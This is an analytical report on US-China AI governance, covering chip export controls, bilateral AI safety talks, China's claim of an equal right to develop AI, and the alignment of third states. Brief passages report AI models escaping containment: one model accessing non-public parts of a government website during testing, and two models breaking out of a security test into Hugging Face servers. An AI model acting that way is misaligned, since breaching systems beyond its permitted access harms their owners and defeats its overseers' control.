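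China could contribute little to such a regime now, because the United States and its partners control nearly all the advanced chips that a third state could buy. That would change if China developed chips good enough to export in large numbers. The United States would then need China's help, as it needed the Soviet Union's in the 1970s, but it would have less to offer in return.

### Leverage or containment

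Supporters of the controls argue that they give China a reason to negotiate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use their lead in AI until their adversaries were "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". The Cairo Review criticises this passage and warns that its supporters misunderstand how great powers behave. Amodei's bargain would also make China a third state, since it would share in the benefits of AI in return for no longer competing. The United States could instead use the same leverage to offer to make China a holder.

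Controls could also help enforce an agreement. In the repeated game with its original payoffs, restraint lasts if the discount factor is at least 0.5. If the United States also supplies China with chips worth 1 per period, and stops when it discovers cheating, China has more to lose and its minimum discount factor falls to 0.4. The benefit depends on whether China expects to keep receiving the chips if it complies. If there is an even chance each period that Washington will cut them off permanently for an unrelated reason, the minimum falls only to 0.46.

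China has good reason to expect interruptions in its supply of American chips. American officials banned and then allowed the H20 within a few months, and the January 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, without public comment. A Chinese company that designed its data centres around the H200 could lose its supply just as suddenly.

Export controls have worked as leverage at least once, in a dispute over trade and minerals rather than AI. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended a rule, in force since September, that extended American trade restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. This was part of a truce in which China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Each side used export controls to make the other relax its own. Washington has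 not publicly offered China chips in exchange for limits on AI development.

Critics reply that the controls convince Beijing that any American proposal for restraint is an attempt to hold China back. The Cairo Review argues that the controls have blocked progress on international AI safety, which cannot succeed without the Chinese government and companies. It also says that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. The Pentagon, however, includes Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu on its list of alleged Chinese military companies. All three received approval to buy American chips.

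American documents support the critics' account of how the policy must look to Beijing. The stated purpose of the January 2026 rule, which relaxed the controls, is to maintain American "technological superiority" and keep the destination country's computing power below that of the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States would never allow China an equal supply of chips, however well China behaved.

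The critics are less convincing when they blame the controls for China's separate chip industry. Beijing set up a national fund for chipmaking in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips an official goal the next year, well before the first controls on AI chips. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would have preferred Nvidia, but restrictions on chipmaking machinery also slowed them down. Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 partly supports both sides, because it suggests that relaxing the controls will not quickly restore China's dependence on American chips and that withholding the H200 no longer gives Washington much leverage.

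### What each side would have to change

The smallest change would be for the United States and China to cooperate only on exports to third states, as the superpowers did on nuclear exports while CoCom continued. The United States would keep its controls on China, and both countries would refuse to supply frontier computing to states that had agreed to abstain. China would need a working system for licensing exports of chips and models, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. But China would be helping to protect an American lead while the United States still denied it the chips to reduce that lead.

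A fuller partnership would replace the American controls on China with a limit both countries had accepted. China might receive an agreed number of chips each year and let inspectors count them. It would then have a reason to stop smuggling, because chips above the quota would violate its own agreement rather than an American rule. It would also have to accept American chips again, at least for some years, and give up some of the secrecy it has defended in nuclear talks.

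Washington would give up part of its lead, but perhaps not much of it. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100s, out of a world total of about 20 million. By the official measure, an H200 is as powerful as an H100. If all the chips approved for export in 2026 were H200s and reached Chinese companies, their share of the world total would rise from 5 to about 9 percent. If they received all 3.4 million chips that exporters applied to send, it would rise to about 19 percent. The actual shares would be lower, because other countries have added chips since the end of 2025.

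The United States would find it harder to give up the ability to change course. If an agreement failed, China would keep any chips it had received. American companies that rent out computing in their own data centres can see who the customer is and stop at any time. Rented computing would therefore be a safer concession than exported chips, but it is the kind of access that the November 2026 rule restricts. Beijing would also like it less, because Washington could switch it off. Selling China advanced chipmaking machines would be the largest concession, because they would help it make its own chips, and no American supplier could cut off that supply.

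Congress might soon limit an American president's ability to offer China more chips in return for restraint. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Proposals in the Senate would let Congress review licences for advanced chips sold to China, and compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. If these became law, a president would have to persuade Congress before making such an offer.

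## Statements and talks: would the United States accept China as an equal?

The American government restricts China's supply of chips, but it has also hosted Xi Jinping in Washington and agreed to discuss AI risks with his officials. Whether this means that the United States accepts China as an equal depends on which kind of equality is meant. American officials could treat China as an equal in talks, giving it the same say over the agenda and asking only for promises that they would also make. They could tolerate Chinese AI as capable as America's. Or they could give China the same legal privilege as the United States by signing an agreement that lets both countries keep what it forbids to others. China could be an equal in one of these ways and not in the others. The NPT, for example, gives China the same privilege as the United States, although China has about an eighth as many warheads.

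### Talks under Biden

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) calls the results of these contacts modest.

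Camp and Bachman thought the most significant advance came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments announced the understanding, which applied to them equally. It demanded little of either, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and it included no way to verify compliance. Camp and Bachman suggested following it with official talks on other military uses of AI.

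### From "G2" to Beijing

On 30 October 2025, shortly before he met Xi in South Korea, Trump wrote on social media that "the G2" would be convening. Economists had used the term in the 2000s for joint US-Chinese leadership of the world economy. Trump did not link it to any AI policy, and the meeting dealt mainly with tariffs, rare earths and farm goods. Chinese officials have usually avoided the term, which would expose China to the accusation it once made against the United States and the Soviet Union, that two powers were trying to rule the world together.

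In May 2026 Trump visited Beijing, the first American president to go to China since 2017. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the two leaders agreed to build a relationship of "strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Arms control specialists use "strategic stability" to mean a balance in which neither side gains by striking first, and American officials had used the phrase mostly about relations with Moscow.

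The phrase therefore seemed to raise China's status, but with little substance behind it. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and no change in the underlying competition. Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful, and thought the meeting had helped move AI into a more practical framework for talks.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

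The two governments held their first AI talks of Trump's second term in September 2026, as part of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi approved the outcome in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

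*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces what each government published about AI. The two versions are nearly identical, and both provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel to communicate about incidents. But the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's name for all AI, while the Chinese government called it AI. The White House also promised another exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government "in November 2026".

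The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use the new name, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But the Chinese government and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept the old one. The difference could matter in a dispute because, outside the Trump administration, "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than humans. A government that wanted to keep quiet about an ordinary model's misbehaviour could argue that it was not an SI incident.

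Neither government has said publicly which incidents it would report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. OpenAI recently disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics during internal training and testing in June 2026. It is unclear from the public terms whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such an incident, and Australia is not part of the channel.

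Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech on 10 November, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command. In September he had also mentioned AI agents that escape control, according to 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026).

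Chinese expectations overlapped with Bessent's but went further. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed common definitions of serious risk, deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for governments that failed to report them. It also called for more countries to have a voice. Bessent did not offer deadlines or consequences, which would turn an exchange of views into an obligation.

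It is unclear whether the dialogue held a second round in November. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date, though a week later Caixin (2026), a Chinese news organisation, still described the next round as set for that month. No report of a second round had appeared by early December, but officials may have met without announcing it. Because the talks grew out of trade consultations, a tariff dispute could interrupt them, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

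### Humans in military decisions

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against its dangers (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The next day Bessent announced a more specific result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne).

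Bessent then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". That wording might require only that a human order an attack, while a rule about every military decision would also cover a drone choosing its target during the attack. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

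Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's general wish to keep AI under human control but does not mention a military agreement. Both governments announced the nuclear understanding of 2024, so the omission leaves some doubt about whether Xi would describe the conversation as Bessent did.

### Equal talks without equal capability

The record supports the view that the United States accepts China as an equal in talks. The two governments have exchanged state visits, published matching terms and accepted the same duties. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump had done the same for him in Washington. Bessent spoke of showing how the two nations could reconcile competition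 with "the responsibilities of leadership".

American officials have not accepted parity with China in AI capability. In January 2025 Trump made it national policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI, and he has said that the main thing in the AI race is beating China. In September he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between keeping that lead and requiring human involvement in military operations, since a government can promise to keep humans in command of its weapons while trying to build better weapons than its rival.

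Washington has not offered China a legal privilege either. No agreement yet bars other states from developing frontier AI, so there is no ban from which the United States and China could be exempted, and Trump's opposition to global rules makes one unlikely soon. The Chinese government has not publicly asked for such a privilege. When a journalist asked in September whether talks with Washington were enough to govern AI worldwide, a Foreign Ministry spokesman answered that the UN should remain the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

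The United States also organises AI cooperation without China. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, it reportedly signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries. When asked about the declaration, China's Foreign Ministry objected to "exclusive small circles", according to Sina News (2026).

Congress may be harder to persuade than the president. The House voted with broad support from both parties to extend export controls to rented computing, and a formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. A president could avoid that requirement by making a political agreement, as Trump has done so far, but the next president could drop it without anyone's approval.

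Public opinion leaves more room for an agreement. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 33 percent of Americans considered China an enemy, down from 42 percent a year earlier. In a Gallup survey that year, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Neither survey asked whether Americans would accept slower progress if it let China catch up, and support might fall considerably if opponents described an agreement in those terms.

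### The argument that Beijing would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against any such agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control. They say Chinese leaders want international limits on AI because they are behind and intend to cheat. In their view, China would speed up as everyone else slowed down, because American law would bind American companies while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore the rules.

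Dodge and Hochberg also think verification is almost impossible, because the same model can draft a contract or a fraudulent email, and switching between them changes nothing an inspector could count. They want the United States to deny China chips, software and talent, press its allies to do the same, and develop AI as fast as it can.

The difference in legal systems is a real problem. Courts, journalists or employees might expose a violation by an American company, while a Chinese company that cheated with official approval would face much less scrutiny. But a country can agree to limits with a rival it expects to cheat if it can detect the cheating in time to respond.

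The Soviet record, which Dodge and Hochberg cite as a warning, supports this better than their conclusion. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme that violated a 1972 treaty with no inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, with American inspectors present, it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles. In 2014, 13 years after those inspections ended, the United States accused Russia of violating the missile treaty.

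Chinese officials have their own reasons for distrust. The United States openly withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. An open withdrawal gives the other side more warning than secret cheating does, but by then Beijing could already have given up chips, secrecy or years of development.

The verification objection is strong against rules on how people use AI but weaker against limits on very large data centres. Dodge and Hochberg cite chip smuggling and Chinese companies' renting of foreign computing as signs that enforcement would fail. Their own proposal has the same weakness, since denying China chips also requires tracking chips across many countries, without China's help. They acknowledge that the present controls are poorly enforced but think better policies could keep the American advantage for up to ten years.

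A country that is behind does not always want limits, as China's refusals in nuclear arms control show. China's answer on AI would depend on the terms offered. An agreement that benefited China could also benefit the United States, by avoiding a race that both might lose control of.

Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media made the reverse accusation, attributing Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If each country's sceptics treat the other's willingness to talk as evidence of weakness, neither government can propose a limit without encouraging the other to hold out for more.

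### How much official words prove

When two governments publish the same terms, they show what they have agreed on paper. Their separate statements are much weaker evidence of what they would concede, because a US president has reason to praise Xi during trade talks whether or not that president would ever accept China as an equal.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Washington would accept parity. The observer also thinks the chance of hearing friendly statements from Washington is 90 percent if it would accept parity and 80 percent if it would not. Hearing such statements then raises the estimate only from 30 to about 33 percent. Suppose instead that Washington lifted its chip controls, which the observer had thought 50 percent likely if it would accept parity and 5 percent likely if it would not. The estimate would then rise from 30 to about 81 percent. Lifting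 the controls is better evidence because a government determined to stay ahead would be reluctant to do it.

Hostile statements are also hard to interpret, because a government preparing to compromise may talk tough to get better terms or reassure its own legislature. Trump's talk of beating China therefore does not rule out an agreement. The chip controls are better evidence, because American companies lose sales under them, and they suggest that the United States wants to keep its lead.

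### How Washington accepted Soviet parity

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a declaration in Moscow that recognised each country's security interests "based on the principle of equality". They also signed two agreements that set numerical limits on weapons. One limited both countries' missile defences equally. The other froze missile launchers for five years. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States with 1,054, although the United States had more bombers and more warheads.

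Nixon was accepting parity that the Soviet Union had already achieved. Moscow had been building missiles rapidly since the mid-1960s and would probably have matched any American attempt to regain superiority. Congress approved the freeze but, at Senator Henry Jackson's urging, asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union. Many members of Congress therefore saw equality as the least the United States should accept, rather than as a concession to Moscow.

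The general declaration had less effect than the numerical limits. It described seeking "unilateral advantage" as inconsistent with good relations, but within a few years the United States and the Soviet Union were backing opposite sides in Angola. The language of strategic stability and reciprocity that Trump and Xi have adopted could have just as little effect if no agreed limits follow.

If Washington treats China as it treated the Soviet Union, it will accept China as an equal in AI only after China has caught up. China is still behind on compute, and American officials still think they can prevent it from catching up.

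But the United States began cooperating with Moscow before the two countries reached nuclear parity. It agreed to a hotline in 1963, when it had more than six times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and presented a joint draft of the NPT in 1967, when it had nearly four times as many. The treaty gave the Soviet Union the same legal privilege as the United States four years before Nixon went to Moscow. This was a small concession for Washington, because the Soviet Union already had the bomb and nobody expected to take it away. A similar privilege for China in frontier AI would be a larger concession, because it would recognise China's right to a technology whose development there Washington is still trying to slow.

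## Statements and conduct: China's claim of an equal right to develop AI

Since 2023 the Chinese government has argued that all states have an equal right to develop AI as well as to use it. The United States has not recognised a Chinese right to frontier AI. China's position is hard to reconcile with asking countries such as Brazil or Indonesia not to develop frontier AI. But China once attacked the NPT as unequal and then joined it in 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state. It also now plans to restrict exports of its own AI technology.

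### Rights, opportunities and access

In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs declared that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It also called for equal rules and for making AI technology available to the public on open-source terms, and it opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. The obvious target was the United States, which tightened its chip controls in the month the initiative was published, but an agreement reserving frontier AI for the United States and China would fit the description just as well.

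In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a weaker version of this claim in a Chinese resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The resolution had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. Its preamble gives states "equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI, which is less than an equal right because a country can have the opportunity to buy chips without anyone having a duty to sell them. The resolution also excludes military AI and is not binding, so a government could endorse it and later support limits on frontier AI as a security measure.

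The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which the ministry published in July 2025, does not mention equal rights. It promises to support countries in developing AI suited to their conditions and to help poorer ones gain access to it. It calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technology, which leaves China free to decide what is sensitive.

Beijing still maintained the stronger claim. Five weeks later, China hosted a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional group that also includes Russia and India. The summit declaration, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, cites the UN resolution as support for an "equal right to develop and use AI", although the resolution contains no such right.

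### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed an international AI organisation in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan also signed, according to the Chinese account of the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July.

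By 9 November the Chinese Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members of the organisation, which it still described as in preparation. Xinhua reported that China had just become the first to ratify the agreement. The Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to Sputnik.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the organisation's aims. China wants it to focus on training and practical projects for developing countries. None of its announced aims involves limiting AI development or inspecting data centres.

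Britain, France and Canada are not on these lists. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the Shanghai conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that she will doubt the organisation's progress until a broader range of countries joins. The organisation could help distribute the benefits of AI, but it does not yet include most of the third states best able to build frontier models.

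### Why the principle conflicts with abstaining

The privilege version of a two-holder arrangement would break the promise of equality, because China would keep what it asked others to give up. The halt version could apply the same rule to every country, but it would stop the development that China says every country has a right to pursue.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped the limits of a security test and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan, writing on the website of Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, called loss of control a growing concern but argued that refusing to develop or use AI was never the answer.

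The NPT deals with a similar conflict by letting members exercise their Article IV right to peaceful nuclear energy only in conformity with its bans on spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. China could likewise interpret its principle as a right to develop AI below some level of danger. This interpretation would be harder to defend than the nuclear version, because AI has no comparable separation between civilian and military uses.

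### Export controls that separate use from technology

On 16 October 2026 China published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export it would ban or allow only with a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work.

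AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would also need permission to deploy models containing restricted technology abroad, but not to let foreigners use those models over the internet. The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or published papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The list is not final, but EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it was published.

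A customer in Jakarta could therefore use a Chinese model but might not be able to obtain the technology behind it. A country allowed to keep frontier AI under a two-tier regime would want much the same restriction.

The immediate purpose of the controls may be to keep Chinese technology from Western buyers. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that officials had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about stopping those buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups. The Commerce Ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). A rule designed to keep technology from American companies is weak evidence that Beijing would refuse it to Indonesia.

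### Why China still allows open-weight models

The exemption for public technology protects one of Chinese AI's main attractions, its free, open-weight models. Zhou Li, a Chinese commentator, notes that the makers of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 have published their models' full weights and charge no licence fee. Zhou also reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. Chinese companies are giving away models with serious offensive uses, although one test cannot establish that GLM-5.3 is more dangerous than Mythos 5.

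RANE (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 7 July that Chinese officials were discussing export limits for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The October draft suggests that China has chosen openness for now.

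Beijing has little reason to close its companies' models if the United States does not do the same. Meta released an open-weight version of its best model in August 2026, so some foreign users would switch to American models.

An example with invented numbers shows when a joint ban would make sense. Suppose a country gains 4 points in foreign customers and influence if only its companies publish models, and 2 if both countries' companies do. Each country loses 3 points if anyone publishes, because criminals and third states can use the models. Each country therefore ends up with 0 if neither publishes and −1 if both do. A country that publishes alone gets 1 and leaves the other with −3. Whatever the other does, each country does better by publishing, although both would prefer that neither did.

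If the two countries face this choice repeatedly, a joint ban can last when the discount factor is at least 0.5. Cheating would be easy to detect because a company cannot publish a model secretly, although it could pass one privately to a third state. But if published models reduced each country's payoff by only 1 instead of 3, each would get 1 when both published, and neither would want a ban. Beijing's interest in stopping open-weight models therefore depends largely on how dangerous it thinks they are.

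### The Qiushi essay

A long essay in Qiushi on 16 November 2026, signed Qing Yuan, suggests that at least part of the Communist Party takes the danger seriously. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also warns that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, systems might develop unintended goals and threaten human survival, and that no country can manage such risks alone.

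The proposed remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing wants governments to begin with less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. Qing opposes imposing a single regulatory model and condemns export controls and "small circles" outside the UN. Qing also calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross, but does not define them. Beijing could use that language to support a universal ban on some kinds of AI, but not to justify an exemption for China and the United States.

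Xi had already spoken of preventing loss of control in his July speech. In DigiChina's collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known reference to that risk specifically in AI. She doubts that the speech shows concern about what Western researchers usually mean by the term, which is AI systems pursuing goals of their own. The Qiushi essay describes that problem explicitly, but it is not a government decision.

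### How firmly Beijing holds the principle

Beijing may sincerely believe that countries have an equal right to develop AI. It has defended equal treatment for three years, has let Chinese companies publish open-weight models, and has itself been denied technology. But its offers to other countries mostly concern using AI. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) promises developing countries 5,000 training opportunities, AI application centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. None of this would enable a country to build a frontier model. A government plan released the same day includes better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), but China is itself short of it.

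Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, doubts that Beijing would support Taiwan's effort to build a language model that reduces its dependence on Chinese data. Taiwan is a special case because Beijing does not recognize it as a state, so a better test of China's commitment to an equal right to develop AI would be whether it helped Vietnam or Brazil build a model that could compete with its own.

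China may also invoke the principle to win support among developing countries. Schaefer argues that China can use the new organisation to draw them towards its AI products, and that it can make foreigners dependent on its open-source models because these are popular. Costigan thinks China aims its statements about equality mainly at countries without frontier companies, whose leaders have more reason than American officials to fear exclusion.

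Those statements also put China on the side of countries that lack AI. Qing cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large models. But in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, China alone had about a third of the notable models. Costigan observes that Beijing's description of itself as part of the developing world is becoming harder to sustain.

The third possibility is that China will give up the principle once it gains a recognised privilege, just as it largely stopped criticising the NPT's inequality after joining as a nuclear-weapon state. China's positions on AI have already shifted as its companies have advanced. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group says officials treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and have paid it more attention as those models approached the frontier. Chinese analysts quoted by Global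 Times explain the export controls by saying that China now exports advanced technology as well as importing it.

The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, because most countries had already accepted the NPT when China joined in 1992. China could claim the privilege of nuclear-weapon status without persuading anyone else to abstain. Under an AI agreement, it would have to persuade members of its own new organisation to do so. In 2020 China also turned down an offer of great-power recognition that came with limits on its arsenal.

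The search for support explains the most evidence, because it accounts for both the generous language and the limits on what China shares. China may also be sincere, since governments often believe in principles that serve their interests. It remains unclear whether Beijing would give up the principle in exchange for privileged treatment, because Washington has not offered any. If China drops the exemption for open-source technology from the final export rules, or refuses technology to friendly countries as well as rivals, the third possibility will look more likely.

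### What Beijing would lose by endorsing two tiers

If China accepted that some states may develop frontier AI and others may not, it would lose its best argument against American export controls. In January 2025, when the Biden administration announced its tiered rule for AI exports, a Chinese spokesman called for openness "instead of building walls, decoupling and discrimination", as Global Times (2025) reported. Once China had accepted unequal rights to develop AI, it could object only to the tier it was placed in.

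By joining a nonproliferation agreement, China would also invite the charge it once made against Washington and Moscow, that two powers were trying to dominate the world together. Xi warned in July against creating "new historical injustice in AI", and critics would quote the phrase back to him. China would be asking countries not to develop frontier AI while hosting an organisation they had joined to gain more access to AI. If the agreement banned publishing advanced models, Chinese companies would also lose some foreign users.

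These losses would be uneven. Togo, Laos and Dominica have signed China's agreement but could not build a frontier model soon under any rules, and cheap access might be worth more to them than a right they cannot use. Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam have more reason to keep the option of building one. Beijing could therefore keep much of its support if it paid for access, but it might lose the countries whose abstention mattered most.

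### Wording that might bridge the gap

The UN resolution is a starting point because China proposed it and the United States supported it. It calls for "equitable and inclusive access to the benefits" of AI. An agreement could turn this into a right for every state to use the best available models for civilian purposes, at a fair price and without political conditions. China's draft export rules already allow something similar in practice because they do not restrict online access.

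The agreement could preserve the appearance of equality by applying a common safety limit to every state and describing the right to develop AI as subject to that limit. China could defend the rules as equal if it and the United States also observed the limit. If they were exempt, governments that read the agreement closely would see the inequality. A narrower exemption might be easier to defend, such as one that allowed frontier development only at supervised sites, with other states helping to run them and sharing the results.

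Shared benefits would also need firmer guarantees than the present texts contain. A company can cut off online access in minutes, and a country that has given up development might need years to build a replacement. The holders could promise several months' notice, or deposit copies of their models with a third party that would keep the service running during a dispute. Even then, other states would be giving up a right to develop AI in return for a right to use it. China's 2023 declaration claimed both rights, so Beijing would have to explain why the right to develop no longer applied to everyone.

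## Conduct of third states: siding with one holder or bargaining with both

No government has yet had to decide whether to give up frontier AI at the joint request of the United States and China. The agreements third states sign and the technology they buy or ban while the two compete are only indirect evidence of how they would respond. Some have joined American technology groups and kept Chinese AI off official devices. Others deal with both countries and use offers from one to get better terms from the other.

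### Joining the American side

Pax Silica is a group led by the US State Department that coordinates supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain signed its first declaration with the United States in December 2025, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and India joined early in 2026, and the European Commission signed for the European Union in June. By then the group had 24 members, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes the group's aim as reducing global dependence on China.

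Members have had to do little so far. In November 2026 ten of them, fewer than half, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from theft and misuse. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily still treated it as a blockade of the AI supply chain in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026).

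In June 2026, 35 countries endorsed a US-led declaration that favours economic growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A nonproliferation agreement would require the same governments to accept the strictest AI regulation yet proposed. A state that joined Pax Silica for chips and light rules might leave if Washington asked it to stop training large models.

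Washington also offers individual members extra inducements, much like the tailored ones in Verdier's model of nuclear bargaining. Panama is to receive $50 million for an AI logistics platform, and the Philippines an economic security zone. Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos have protested against the planned zone, which would cover about 3,000 football fields. A later Philippine government could withdraw from a commitment that so many voters dislike.

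Membership does not guarantee access to chips either. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration, and within days the Commerce Department filed its rule restricting chip sales to Singapore and other suspected routes to China. This gives other governments a reason to doubt any promise of AI access in return for abstaining.

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, is a more direct attempt to win customers. It offers foreign buyers complete packages of American chips, data storage, models, security software and applications. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) reports that American-led groups of companies apply to supply the packages and may get faster export licences, while Chinese companies and technology are excluded. Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports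 Program* explains that one official aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

Companies had submitted 78 applications when the first round closed, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That number measures how many Americans want to sell, but it does not measure how many governments want to buy on these terms. Under a two-holder arrangement, similar packages could reward states for abstaining. But the current packages are meant to keep Chinese technology out, and Washington could hardly pursue that aim while running the arrangement with China.

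### Bans on DeepSeek and opinion surveys

Several governments restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek after it became popular in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority blocked it that month. Taiwan and Australia banned it from government systems within days, and the Czech government did the same in July. In South Korea, several ministries blocked it on their computers and the privacy regulator stopped new downloads for about ten weeks.

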